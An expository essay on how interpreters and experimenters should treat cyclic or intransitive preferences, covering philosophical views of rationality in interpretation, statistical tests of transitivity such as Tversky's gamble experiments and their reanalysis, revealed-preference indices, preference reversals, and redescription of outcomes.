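The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal denied that interpreters should make people's actions look as rational as possible. People are often irrational, in his view, but they have a "second-order disposition" towards rationality, meaning that they tend to correct themselves when someone points out a lapse in rationality in terms they can understand. A first-order disposition would show up in the choices themselves. Someone with only the second-order disposition might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, then change one of those choices when a friend shows her the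 cycle.

This is a factual claim about people, and experimenters can test it by showing volunteers their own inconsistencies. Davidson's sessions with Carlsmith didn't test it, because nobody told the subjects that they had been inconsistent. The claim also restricts the view to agents that can follow an explanation, so the view is of little use for studying rats.

Levi requires less of the agent's behaviour, and he treats attitudes as commitments. The movement of a pen in signing a contract creates an obligation when we judge it by contract law. As Hinzen explains, Levi thinks that what people say and do creates attitudes in a similar way when we judge it by a standard of rationality. Just as someone who breaks a promise has still made it, an agent who fails to act on a preference, or on what follows from it, can still have that preference.

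Levi distinguishes therapy from inquiry. A person who has lost track of what her attitudes commit her to needs therapy, which in his broad sense includes training and memory aids. If she is wondering whether to change a commitment, she needs inquiry, because she has to justify the change.

He also defends keeping the full standard, even though nobody meets it. He argues that if we relaxed it to allow for people's limited memory and composure, a more stressful situation would force us to relax it again, until nothing interesting remained. Cherniak disagrees, and thinks a reasonable standard has to take account of people's limits even when it describes what they ought to do. Most of the valid inferences open to a person at any moment are useless to her, and he thinks she would be foolish to spend her life making them.

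Circular preferences create a special difficulty for Levi. Suppose an agent has committed itself to A over B, B over C and C over A. By transitivity, the first two commit it to A over C, which contradicts the third. The second and third commit it to B over A, and the third and first to C over B. It has commitments in both directions on every pair, so reminding it of them won't help it choose. It has to give one up, and transitivity doesn't determine which, so it needs inquiry rather than therapy.

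Hinzen admires the ingenuity of the view but complains that it doesn't show how to explain what people do. It also applies equally well to governments and institutions, so it is not specifically about human minds.

A more basic problem for preference attribution is that a choice rarely makes clear whether the agent has taken on a commitment. When an agent picks A over B in 65% of trials, it may have taken on a commitment and broken it in the other 35%, or it may never have taken one on. We can ask a person which it was, but it is unclear what evidence would settle the question for a pigeon.

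### Intelligible without being rational

A man believes that if a company is bankrupt, he will lose his savings. He dreads this, so he concludes that the company isn't bankrupt. No theory of good reasoning recommends this inference, but once we know he thinks this way, we can understand what he does and perhaps predict what he will believe about his health.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gives wishful thinking of this kind as one example in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*. Another is infant feeding in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed in proportion. One woman who moved to Bavaria from the north was threatened when she breastfed, so a few mothers may have had good reasons to conform. Most seem to have copied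 the women around them without weighing the matter, although the effects on the children were visible. The rule "do what the people around you do" explains the pattern, even though it was a terrible rule to follow.

Grüne-Yanoff distinguishes two requirements for explanations that diverge in such cases. The first is that an explanation should make the agent look as rational as possible. The second is that it should make the action intelligible, by giving a general rule that leads from the agent's attitudes to the action. He thinks explanations have to meet only the second.

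Norms of rationality apply to agents who are deciding what to think or do, whereas the requirement of intelligibility applies to theorists, including those who explain earthquakes. Grüne-Yanoff argues that a person who always makes the same logical mistake is no more rational than one who reasons with no pattern at all, because no norm ranks one kind of bad reasoning above another. But we can use a person's reasoning to explain her conclusions only in the first case.

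For preferences, he points to a 1972 paper in which the philosopher Thomas Schwartz defined a way of choosing based on intransitive preferences. If circular preferences can systematically determine choices, a theorist can use them to explain those choices.

The norm is harder to set aside when people have to act on their own preferences. Someone deciding which house to rent can't treat a cycle in her preferences as merely a fact about herself, because she still has to choose a house. She can, however, explain where she chose to live ten years ago without judging the choice.

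### Coherence as a working assumption

As a method, the regulative view places no requirements on the agent. Weber recommended assuming rationality because any action has too many possible explanations. Habits, moods, prejudices and half-remembered plans could all have played a part, and the interpreter needs a starting point. He compared the assumption to the chemist's or physicist's absolute vacuum, and thought that real events seldom if ever match such a model exactly. Lee gives the example of Newton, who derived Kepler's laws by assuming that the sun stays still, although the earth's pull moves it slightly.

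The frictionless plane shows how a false assumption can be useful. Without friction, a block would accelerate down a slope at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. A real block accelerates more slowly, and a physicist can use the difference to calculate how much friction there is.

If the three-option agent ranks A first, then B, then C, it should always choose the higher option. But it chooses the lower one in 35% of trials between A and B, 30% between B and C, and 60% between A and C. Carelessness could explain the first two figures but not the third, because even an agent that paid no attention would choose the lower option only about half the time. Something else must be affecting the choice between A and C. If the interpreter can't find it, she should consider giving up the ranking.

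Davidson abandoned this method after his model failed to predict how people's choices would change, and Lee thinks he drew the wrong lesson. The failure was limited, since his subjects became more consistent over time, which gave some support to transitivity as a description of where their choices were heading. Davidson could have treated the axioms as idealisations that don't apply to every decision, and tried to work out when they do. Instead, he made coherence a condition for having preferences at all, so no later experiment could count against it.

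The axioms also hid preference reversals from Davidson. He and Suppes defined indifference so that a person who chose each of two options over the other on different occasions counted as indifferent between them. Suppose she chose one gamble when the experimenter described the pair as gains, and the other when he described the same pair as losses. Lee points out that Davidson and Suppes would have recorded indifference. Kahneman and Tversky recorded a reversal of preference, and this framing effect became one of their best-known findings.

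They could do this because they had given up Ramsey's method. They assumed that people believed the probabilities stated in each problem, so they no longer had to find points of indifference or rely on transitivity. Kahneman later studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for giving up an object than they would pay to get it, which experimenters can use to produce intransitive preferences. The new assumption about belief was also an idealisation, since people may not believe the odds an experimenter gives them. This fits Lee's argument, because researchers learned something by changing which assumption they held fixed.

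Davidson could have tried to explain reversals by dividing the mind into separate parts, but Lee notes that he never developed this explanation. She sees her method in more recent psychology. Some researchers, following the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, assume that volunteers interpret questions as cooperative listeners would. A volunteer who gives a wrong answer may then have answered a different question from the one the experimenter meant, so experimenters have begun to check how people understood the question. They also revise Grice's norms when the evidence contradicts them.

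Economists often liken perfect rationality to the ideal gas laws, but Cherniak thinks it is frequently more like phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. His objection is strongest where the best action depends on a very hard deduction. Noticing that preferences among three options form a cycle isn't hard, and there the idealisation may be close enough to be useful.

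It is also unclear how far to revise the assumption of perfect rationality once it fails. Jago describes a chess player who knows the rules and the position, which together determine a winning line, but who runs out of time and loses. We have to suppose that he is less than perfectly rational, but no single lower level of rationality will fit every case, because a mathematician may understand very complicated results in her own field and miss simpler ones elsewhere. Jago prefers to start with a few beliefs and add what the agent could work out from them. He keeps perfect rationality only as a description of what the agent's judgements commit it to.

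The philosopher David Henderson suggested a more flexible form of charity, in which interpreters are most charitable where the evidence suggests that people usually get things right. Ultimately, they should look for attitudes they can explain, whether rational or not. For preferences, this means that someone's cyclic preferences among houses are a weak reason to expect cyclic preferences among jams.

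### What stops an interpreter from attributing anything?

A defender of the constitutive view will say that if coherence is optional, interpreters can attribute whatever they like. They could say that a woman who always chooses coffee prefers tea but perversely chooses against her preference. Cherniak similarly argues that if a theory requires no rationality at all, attitudes don't have to lead to any particular behaviour, so every action is equally likely and no evidence could count against an attribution.

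Grüne-Yanoff replies that the demand for a good explanation already limits what an interpreter can attribute. He illustrates this with "tonk", a connective invented by the logician Arthur Prior. Its rules let us infer "p tonk q" from any sentence p, and q from "p tonk q", so someone who reasons with tonk can get from any belief to any other. An interpreter who attributed such reasoning to an agent could accommodate anything the agent did, and so would explain none of it. Attributing circular preferences, by contrast, gives us definite expectations. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we should expect it to choose A over B, and we would have reason to doubt the attribution if it kept choosing B.

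This doesn't deal with the perverse coffee drinker, however, because "choose what you least prefer" is a general rule that excludes just as much behaviour as "choose what you most prefer". With the ranking reversed, it makes exactly the same predictions. Grüne-Yanoff also lets theorists appeal to simplicity and plausibility, but the perverse account is hardly more complicated than the ordinary one. We reject it because a preference has to be connected with choice, as Davidson's argument about identifying attitudes implies. But the tenant's preferences have that connection for each pair of options, even though they form a circle.

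### After Davidson allows local failures

Davidson and Levi would both say that the tenant has broken a standard she already accepts. They would still disagree about someone who broke it nearly all the time. On Levi's view, that person could fail a great many times and still have her commitments, as long as we could see her as trying to meet them.

The disagreement with Grüne-Yanoff is sharper. A program could choose between cards arranged in a ring of eleven, where each card beats the next five clockwise and loses to the other five. A third of the possible sets of three cards would then form a cycle, the highest proportion possible with eleven options, but anyone who knew the rule could predict every choice.

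On Davidson's view, the program has no preferences among the cards, because its circular choices are not a local fault in an otherwise orderly pattern. Grüne-Yanoff stresses that a theory like Schwartz's, by contrast, allows for widespread and systematic violations of transitivity. Davidson also cannot object that the choices are unpredictable. If "prefers" seems the wrong word for something so simple, it would seem just as wrong for a program that always took the card with the highest number, whose choices would fit a ranking perfectly.

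The sides also differ over what a single failure can show. Lee quotes a 2001 essay in which Davidson returned to the comparison with length and wrote that one failure of transitivity would make the entire theory false. That is hard to reconcile with what he had said about the tenant. By contrast, someone who uses coherence only as a method can stop assuming transitivity for the tenant's choice of house and still assume it for her choice of groceries.

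For the three-option agent, the views lead to different next steps.

| View | What it asks of the agent | What the interpreter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive view (Davidson) | Attitudes that are coherent on the whole | Look for a better description of the options or a change of mind. If the agent's other choices are no more orderly, stop attributing preferences. |
| Minimal rationality | Some of the appropriate inferences and corrections | Find out whether the agent ever has all three options in mind at once. Attribute the cycle if the agent is reasonable enough elsewhere. |
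| Principle of humanity | Errors like ours | Ask whether we would choose this way in its place. If so, attribute the preferences that we would have. |
| Second-order disposition (Føllesdal) | A tendency to correct lapses | Show the agent the circle and see what it changes. |
| Commitments (Levi) | Commitments that it tries to meet | Find out which comparisons the agent stands by, and ask which it would give up. |
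| Intelligibility | A general rule leading from its attitudes to its choices | Attribute the cycle if it explains the choices and predicts new ones. |
| Working assumption (Weber, Lee) | Nothing | Start from the ranking A, B, C and look for whatever favours C over A. Drop the ranking if nothing turns up. |

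## Checking that the choices are really inconsistent

These next steps all depend on the three-option agent really choosing in a circle, and its percentages don't establish that. They come from a limited number of trials, so an agent with a consistent ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. An agent whose ranking keeps changing can also produce one, however many trials are run.

Suppose the agent made 20 choices for each pair, so it chose C over A 12 times. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.25), so the agent could easily be indifferent between A and C. Even the agent's largest majority, 14 choices of B over C, has a p-value of about 0.06. With 200 choices for each pair, the same 60% would mean 120 choices of C over A, and a fair coin lands heads at least 120 times in 200 tosses only about 0.3% of the time.

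Indifference also makes false cycles common. An agent that tossed a coin for every choice among three options, over 21 trials per pair, would produce a cycle of majorities one time in four, because two of the eight possible combinations of majorities are cycles. Most experiments force people to pick one of the two options, so they can't say that they are indifferent. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, recommend letting them say so.

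### What transitivity requires of percentages

Transitivity is a condition on preferences, so an experimenter who observes percentages needs a rule that links the two. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted a person as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. Under this rule, the axiom becomes weak stochastic transitivity. Writing P(x,y) for the probability of choosing x over y, it requires that:

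if P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½.

Strong stochastic transitivity has the same "if" clause but requires P(x,z) to be at least the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). The three-option agent chooses A over B 65% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, so the weak condition requires it to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 70%. It chooses A over C 40% of the time, which violates both conditions.

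The strong condition holds if every option has a score on a single scale and the percentages depend only on the gaps between scores. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that the gap between x and z must then be at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z. But sensible people can violate the strong condition. Suppose a child always prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one, and is torn between the plain bicycle and a pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, even though she would still be torn between them.

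A person can violate even weak stochastic transitivity while having a transitive ranking at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to meet. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. Her ranking on each day is transitive. The cycle appears only when the student combines the days, just as three voters with transitive rankings can produce a circular majority vote.

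### Three explanations of the same percentages

The three-option agent may have a single ranking but apply it unreliably. Statisticians often use the Bradley-Terry model to rank competitors from their results against each other, and it can also describe this kind of unreliable choice. It gives each option x a positive score s(x) and sets the probability of choosing x over y at s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)).

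When every pair comes up equally often, the order of the best-fitting scores depends only on each option's total number of wins. With 20 trials per pair, A wins 13 times against B and 8 times against C, for a total of 21 wins out of 40. B also wins 21, and C wins 18. The model therefore gives A and B the same score and predicts that the agent will choose A over B half the time, although it did so 65% of the time. It also predicts that A and B will each beat C 55% of the time, but A did so 40% of the time and B 70%.

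All three predictions are wrong by 15 percentage points, always in the direction of the cycle. These errors are enough to reject the model even with 20 trials per pair (p ≈ 0.02 on a chi-squared test), although 20 trials are too few to show that the agent prefers C to A. An interpreter can therefore have good evidence against a single scale without good evidence of a cycle.

The method in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates any set of pairwise comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms a cycle. We measure each percentage by its distance from 50, which gives 15 for A over B, 20 for B over C and 10 for C over A. In the ranking part, the three numbers must add up to zero. Ours add up to 45, so the cyclic part is 15 for each pair, and subtracting it leaves a ranking part of 0, 5 and −5. This ranking has A and B tied, 5 points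 ahead of C, so the cyclic part is three times as large as the largest gap in the ranking.

The same percentages can also come from a mixture of rankings, where the agent has a coherent ranking each time it chooses, but the ranking varies at random, like the adviser's. The following mixture fits the percentages exactly.

| Ranking, best first | How often the agent has it | A over B | B over C | C over A |
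|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35% | 35% | 35% | – |
| B, C, A | 30% | – | 30% | 30% |
| C, A, B | 30% | 30% | – | 30% |
| B, A, C | 5% | – | 5% | – |
| Total | 100% | 65% | 70% | 60% |

Other mixtures fit equally well, so the percentages don't reveal how often the agent has each ranking.

Mixtures can't explain everything, however. No ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three comparisons. The average number of agreements across a mixture is therefore also at most two. Since that average is the sum of the three choice shares, we get a test:

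P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

For the three-option agent, the sum is 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.95, which passes. Each ranking also agrees with at least one of the comparisons, so the sum must be at least 1. This lower limit rules out an equally strong cycle in the opposite direction. With up to five options, if the percentages pass this test in both directions for every three options, some mixture of rankings fits them.

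The sum test and weak stochastic transitivity can disagree in either direction. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices rank A over B over C, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But he chooses C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and no mixture of rankings could produce his choices.

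The remaining explanation is that the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but makes mistakes. Error rates of 35%, 30% and 40% reproduce its percentages. An agent with a steady cycle passes the sum test whenever its three error rates add up to at least 100%, because its shares add up to 300% minus that total. Passing the test therefore isn't evidence against a cycle, although failing it is evidence against a mixture of rankings.

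### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky tried to produce cycles using five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average payout rose steadily from $1.46 to $1.83. Students saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to take the larger prize when the chances looked similar, and the better chance when the chances clearly differed.

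He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and invited back the eight whose choices roughly fitted this rule. They came once a week for five weeks and compared each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with irrelevant gambles in between to make it harder to remember earlier choices.

One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's tests rejected it for five of them at the 5% level. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted. After the experiment, one student described using almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. The student said he didn't think it could lead to intransitive choices, but he wasn't sure.

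Regenwetter and colleagues challenge Tversky's statistics and his conclusion. They report that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found only one statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky had used the standard chi-squared distribution, which is generally wrong for hypotheses made up of inequalities. Even a significant violation would have shown only that the student's majority choices formed a cycle, and a mixture of rankings can produce such a cycle.

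They then applied the sum test with the correct distribution. Six students failed it numerically, including the one just described, who chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a sum of 2.15. But sampling error could easily account for his results (p = 0.34). Only one student's failure was statistically significant. Since Tversky had selected the eight students most likely to show cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that this failure might also be due to chance.

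They also ran a new version of the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without selecting people who seemed prone to cycles. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for each pair within three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, one gave every gamble the same average payout, and one offered prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two failed the sum test significantly, and both came from the same student. With a 5% error rate, one would expect two or three failures by chance.

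Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that preferences appear to be generally transitive. They argue that their test was powerful because it rejected 76.6% of data sets simulated from choice probabilities picked at random outside the range that mixtures allow. But this is weak evidence that the test can detect noisy cycles, whose probabilities often fall inside that range. The three-option agent could have a genuine cycle and complete a million trials without failing the test. Regenwetter and colleagues' results do show that most of the choices are compatible with transitive preferences, which seriously weakens the case for citing Tversky's percentages as proof of intransitive ones.

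### Looking at whole patterns of choice

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but thinks the sum test has the same flaw it was meant to fix. Like weak stochastic transitivity, it uses only the choice percentages for each pair and ignores which choices occurred together.

He compares two invented people who each face all three pairs once in every block of trials, for 100 blocks. The first person's choices fit the ranking ABC in 33 blocks, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. The second person's choices form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 66 blocks and the opposite cycle in the other 34. Both people choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time, so both pass the sum test, even though the first person's choices are transitive in every block and the second person's in none.

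Birnbaum therefore looks at each block as a whole. In his "true and error" model, a person's preferences stay fixed within a block, though they may not be transitive, and she sometimes makes mistakes when choosing. To measure how often she does, the experimenter presents the same pair twice in the block, with other choices in between. If the error rate for that pair is e, her two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she prefers. For example, if they differ in 18% of blocks, e is 10%. The experimenter can then estimate how often she has each pattern of preferences without assuming that any of them is transitive.

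In another invented record of 200 blocks, a person chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 59.5%. The shares add up to 1.99, which just passes the sum test, but 71 of the blocks contain the complete cycle. The best model with only transitive preferences fits badly. The data fit almost perfectly with a model in which the person has cyclic preferences in 66% of blocks and the ranking A, C, B in the rest.

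This method can rule out some explanations for the three-option agent. If the agent chose a ranking at the start of each block and made no mistakes, no block would contain a cycle, and it would always give the same answer when a pair was repeated within a block. If it instead had a fixed cyclic preference and made errors on the three pairs at rates of 35%, 30% and 40%, its choices would form that cycle in about 27% of blocks (0.65 × 0.70 × 0.60), and it would give the same answer to a repeated choice between A and B only 54.5% of the time.

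An agent that drew a fresh ranking for every choice would produce the same numbers, because its choices within a block would also be independent. The experimenter would need other evidence, such as information about what makes the ranking change. The student, for example, could explain his adviser's choices once he knew where she taught. Without such evidence, the experimenter can't tell whether the agent has a cyclic preference or many short-lived transitive ones. The difference matters for the constitutive view, which can readily accept the short-lived rankings as preferences.

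Later studies have not settled how common real cycles are. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment didn't reproduce his pattern of intransitive behaviour. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals who violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having a cyclic preference at any moment.

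Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times as evidence. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better to them, so response times can help distinguish a real preference from a near-tie decided by noise. In two existing data sets, they found that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations reflected genuinely nontransitive preferences, which no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain. This is the strongest of these challenges to the idea that apparent cycles are only noise, although it assumes that response times are a good guide to strength of preference.

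Noise can also produce apparent violations of independence. Suppose someone prefers the safer option in both of Allais's choices, strongly in the first and only slightly in the second. She will probably make more mistakes in the second choice, so she will choose safe then risky (the Allais pattern) more often than risky then safe. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this explanation with new experimental data in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* and found a systematic preference for the Allais pattern that noise couldn't explain.

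### How serious is a violation?

Economists often have records of purchases rather than of repeated choices between pairs. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, economists say she has revealed a preference for x over y. Assuming she always wants more, the preference is strict if y cost less than x, because she could have bought y and had money left for something else.

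The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, she never reveals a strict preference for y over x. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases meets this condition if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good explains all of them.

Suppose a shopper buys apples and loaves of bread in two different weeks.

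| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

In each week, she could have bought the other basket and saved $2. She therefore reveals a strict preference for the first basket in week 1 and for the second in week 2, which violates the axiom.

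Afriat's index measures how badly she violates the axiom by how much we would have to shrink her budgets, when working out what she could have afforded, to remove the contradiction. If we treat each $10 budget as $8, she could only just have afforded the other basket, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. It remains at any budget above $8, so her index is 8/10, or 0.8, where 1 would mean complete consistency.

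The money pump index measures how much a trader could gain from her, as a share of her spending. A trader who could buy at one week's prices and sell to her in the other week would buy the apple-heavy basket for $8 at week 1 prices and sell it to her for $10 in week 2. He would also buy the bread-heavy basket for $8 at week 2 prices and sell it to her for $10 in week 1. His profit would be $4 on her total spending of $20, so the index is 0.2.

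Counting the cycles instead can be misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, it creates one cycle of three numbers. If the exception is preferring 0 to 101, it creates a hundred such cycles, although reversing that one preference would still remove them all.

An economist should also check that the shopper's purchases could have violated the axiom. If her income doubled from one week to the next while prices stayed the same, and she spent all of it in both weeks, no purchases could have violated it. A high consistency score is stronger evidence of coherent preferences when a shopper who filled her basket at random would usually have scored lower.

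Even a clear violation may not be a failure of transitivity. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) develops a theory of spending in which consumers' preferences vary at random and may be cyclic. Allowing cycles alone wouldn't explain the choices of the shopper in the table, because she contradicts herself over just two baskets. Either her preference changed between the weeks, she made a mistake, or one of the economist's other assumptions is wrong.

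### Finding the assumption that failed

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a contradiction of this kind in the early 1970s. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot with a larger prize, but then set a higher selling price for the long shot. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $50. She also says the lowest price she would accept is $8 for the safer bet and $11 for the long shot. If these prices show what the bets are worth to her, she should prefer the long shot, since she presumably prefers $11 to $8. But she chose the safer bet.

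This looks like a failure of transitivity, but that assumes pricing and choosing reveal the same preference. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether the cause was intransitivity or a mismatch between pricing and choosing. They offered people a choice between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices, such as $9 for the woman in the example. Since she has already chosen the safer bet over the long shot, her answers show which explanation applies to her.

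| $9 or the long shot? | $9 or the safer bet? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $9 | Transitivity: she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $9, and $9 to the safer bet |
| $9 | $9 | Her price for the long shot was too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Her price for the safer bet was too low |
| $9 | Safer bet | Both prices were wrong |

Only the answers in the first row form a cycle of choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that intransitivity explained only a small minority of reversals, and that most came from people overpricing the long shot. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, describes other experiments suggesting that this happens because people concentrate on the chance of winning when they choose between bets, but on the prize when they set a price.

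Fioretti notes that theorists have also tried to explain reversals by giving up independence or completeness. Independence matters because experimenters often encourage honest prices by drawing a random offer and buying the bet if the offer is at least as high as the seller's price. Naming a price then becomes a choice between lotteries, and a seller who violates independence may do best by naming a price other than what the bet is worth to her. If she has no definite preference between the bets, which violates completeness, her answer may depend on which question she is asked.

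Fioretti concludes from preference reversal that preferences are neither stable nor coherent, so no utility function exists. The 1990 results don't support so strong a conclusion, because someone could choose by a stable ranking and still be bad at setting prices. But Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman treated people's choices as the standard when they called the prices wrong. An interpreter who thinks prices reveal people's values better than choices do could use the same answers to argue that the choices were wrong.

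## Redescribing the options

If a cycle survives these checks, the interpreter can ask whether the agent sees the options the way the experimenter does. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for his host. In the version in Mamou's (2018) *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, the guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle, but nobody would think he was confused.

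It is rude to take the big apple and leave the host the small one, but not to take it and leave her the orange. If "big apple, taken politely" and "big apple, taken rudely" are different outcomes, the guest's choices fit a ranking, with the polite big apple first, then the orange, the small apple and the rude big apple. An interpreter can test this explanation by checking whether the guest takes the big apple over the small one after learning that his host hates big apples.

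Redescription can also make the popular answers to the Allais problem coherent. Someone who takes the gamble in the first choice and draws ticket 100 gets nothing, knowing that she could have had a million for certain. Getting nothing in the second choice may hurt less, because she would probably have got nothing anyway.

Suppose ordinary "nothing" has a utility of 0, a million has 1 and five million has 1.2. In the second choice, the 10% chance of five million has an expected utility of 0.12 and the 11% chance of a million has 0.11, so she takes the chance of five million. If r is the utility of getting nothing after giving up a sure million, the gamble in the first choice has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.12 + 0.01r. This is less than 1, the utility of the sure million, only if r is below −1. So regret would have to lower the utility of "nothing" by more than a million would raise it.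 If five million had a utility of only 1.11, r would only have to be below −0.1.

This explanation is testable too. If the organiser announces the winning ticket, someone who chose the 10% chance of five million may learn that ticket 100 came up and that the other option would have paid her a million. If people want to avoid this kind of regret, announcing the ticket should lead more of them to choose the 11% chance of a million.

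### A repair that always works

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives a recipe that removes any cycle of this kind. For the three-option agent, we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The agent's majority choices then fit a ranking of A-with-B, B, C and A-with-C, from most to least preferred.

The Bradley-Terry model, which was wrong by 15 percentage points on every pair when there were three options, also fits the percentages when there are four. Scores of about 1.86 for A-with-B, 1 for B, 0.43 for C and 0.29 for A-with-C reproduce all three. But the model could have matched almost any percentages, because only the ratios between the scores matter, which leaves three adjustable numbers to fit three percentages.

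If we split B and C in the same way, no outcome appears in more than one comparison. Transitivity only constrains comparisons that share an outcome, so no choices could violate it.

John Broome pressed this objection, which philosophers call the emptiness problem, against moderate followers of David Hume. As Broome (1993) explains in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, these moderates hold that no preference is irrational on its own, but some combinations of preferences are. If people can redescribe their options however they like, no combination is irrational either.

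Filipović illustrates the problem with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Splitting "Fiat" into two options, one for each alternative, makes Herb as consistent as the polite guest, although his preferences look much less sensible than the guest's.

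### Which differences count?

Broome's own example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering and stay at home. He doesn't mind turning it down for Rome, because going there seems cultured to him.

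Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, then it counts as two different outcomes for Maurice, depending on the alternative. Buying Fiat remains a single outcome for Herb, because Volkswagen's presence on the list doesn't affect what a Fiat share earns. For the three-option agent, we can split A only if the presence of B or C gives A a feature worth caring about. Broome also considers allowing the split but requiring the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that have no such difference. The agent would then be irrational to prefer A-with-B to A-with-C, even though its ranking is transitive.

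Filipović doubts that anyone can say which features are worth caring about. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing that after turning down a trip to see them. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. Broome seems to need a list of feelings that people may rationally have.

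Another drawback of Broome's rule is that it can get in the way of finding out what people's preferences are, even if it may help to judge them. Suppose a hotel guest always takes a large room over a small one unless the large room is number 13. If it is irrational to care about the number, the rule treats all the large rooms as the same outcome, and the guest's choices look inconsistent. An interpreter who wants to predict his next choice should treat room 13 as a different outcome and conclude that he is superstitious.

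Pettit (1991), in *Decision theory and folk psychology*, starts instead from what the agent cares about. As Mamou and Thoma report, he holds that people's attitudes to outcomes come from their attitudes to the outcomes' properties. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema, but going will disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him, so the outing has one property he likes and another he doesn't.

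On this approach, the interpreter can split A only by naming a property that the agent cares about and that A has in one pairing but not the other. Rudeness and the number 13 both qualify. "Being offered with C" could qualify only if there is some reason to think the agent cares about it, beyond the fact that splitting A would remove the cycle.

James Dreier, another philosopher, turned a similar idea into a test, which Filipović describes in detail. If Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, he must also prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because for him the offer of mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he says he would still rather go mountaineering, this redescription doesn't make his preferences transitive.

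For the three-option agent, the split implies a preference for A-with-B over C. On the scores above, it should choose A-with-B about 81% of the time. No experimenter can offer this choice, because offering A against C turns A into A-with-C. Dreier's test therefore rules out the split if the agent says it lacks this preference. If the agent can't answer hypothetical questions, the test neither supports nor rules out the split.

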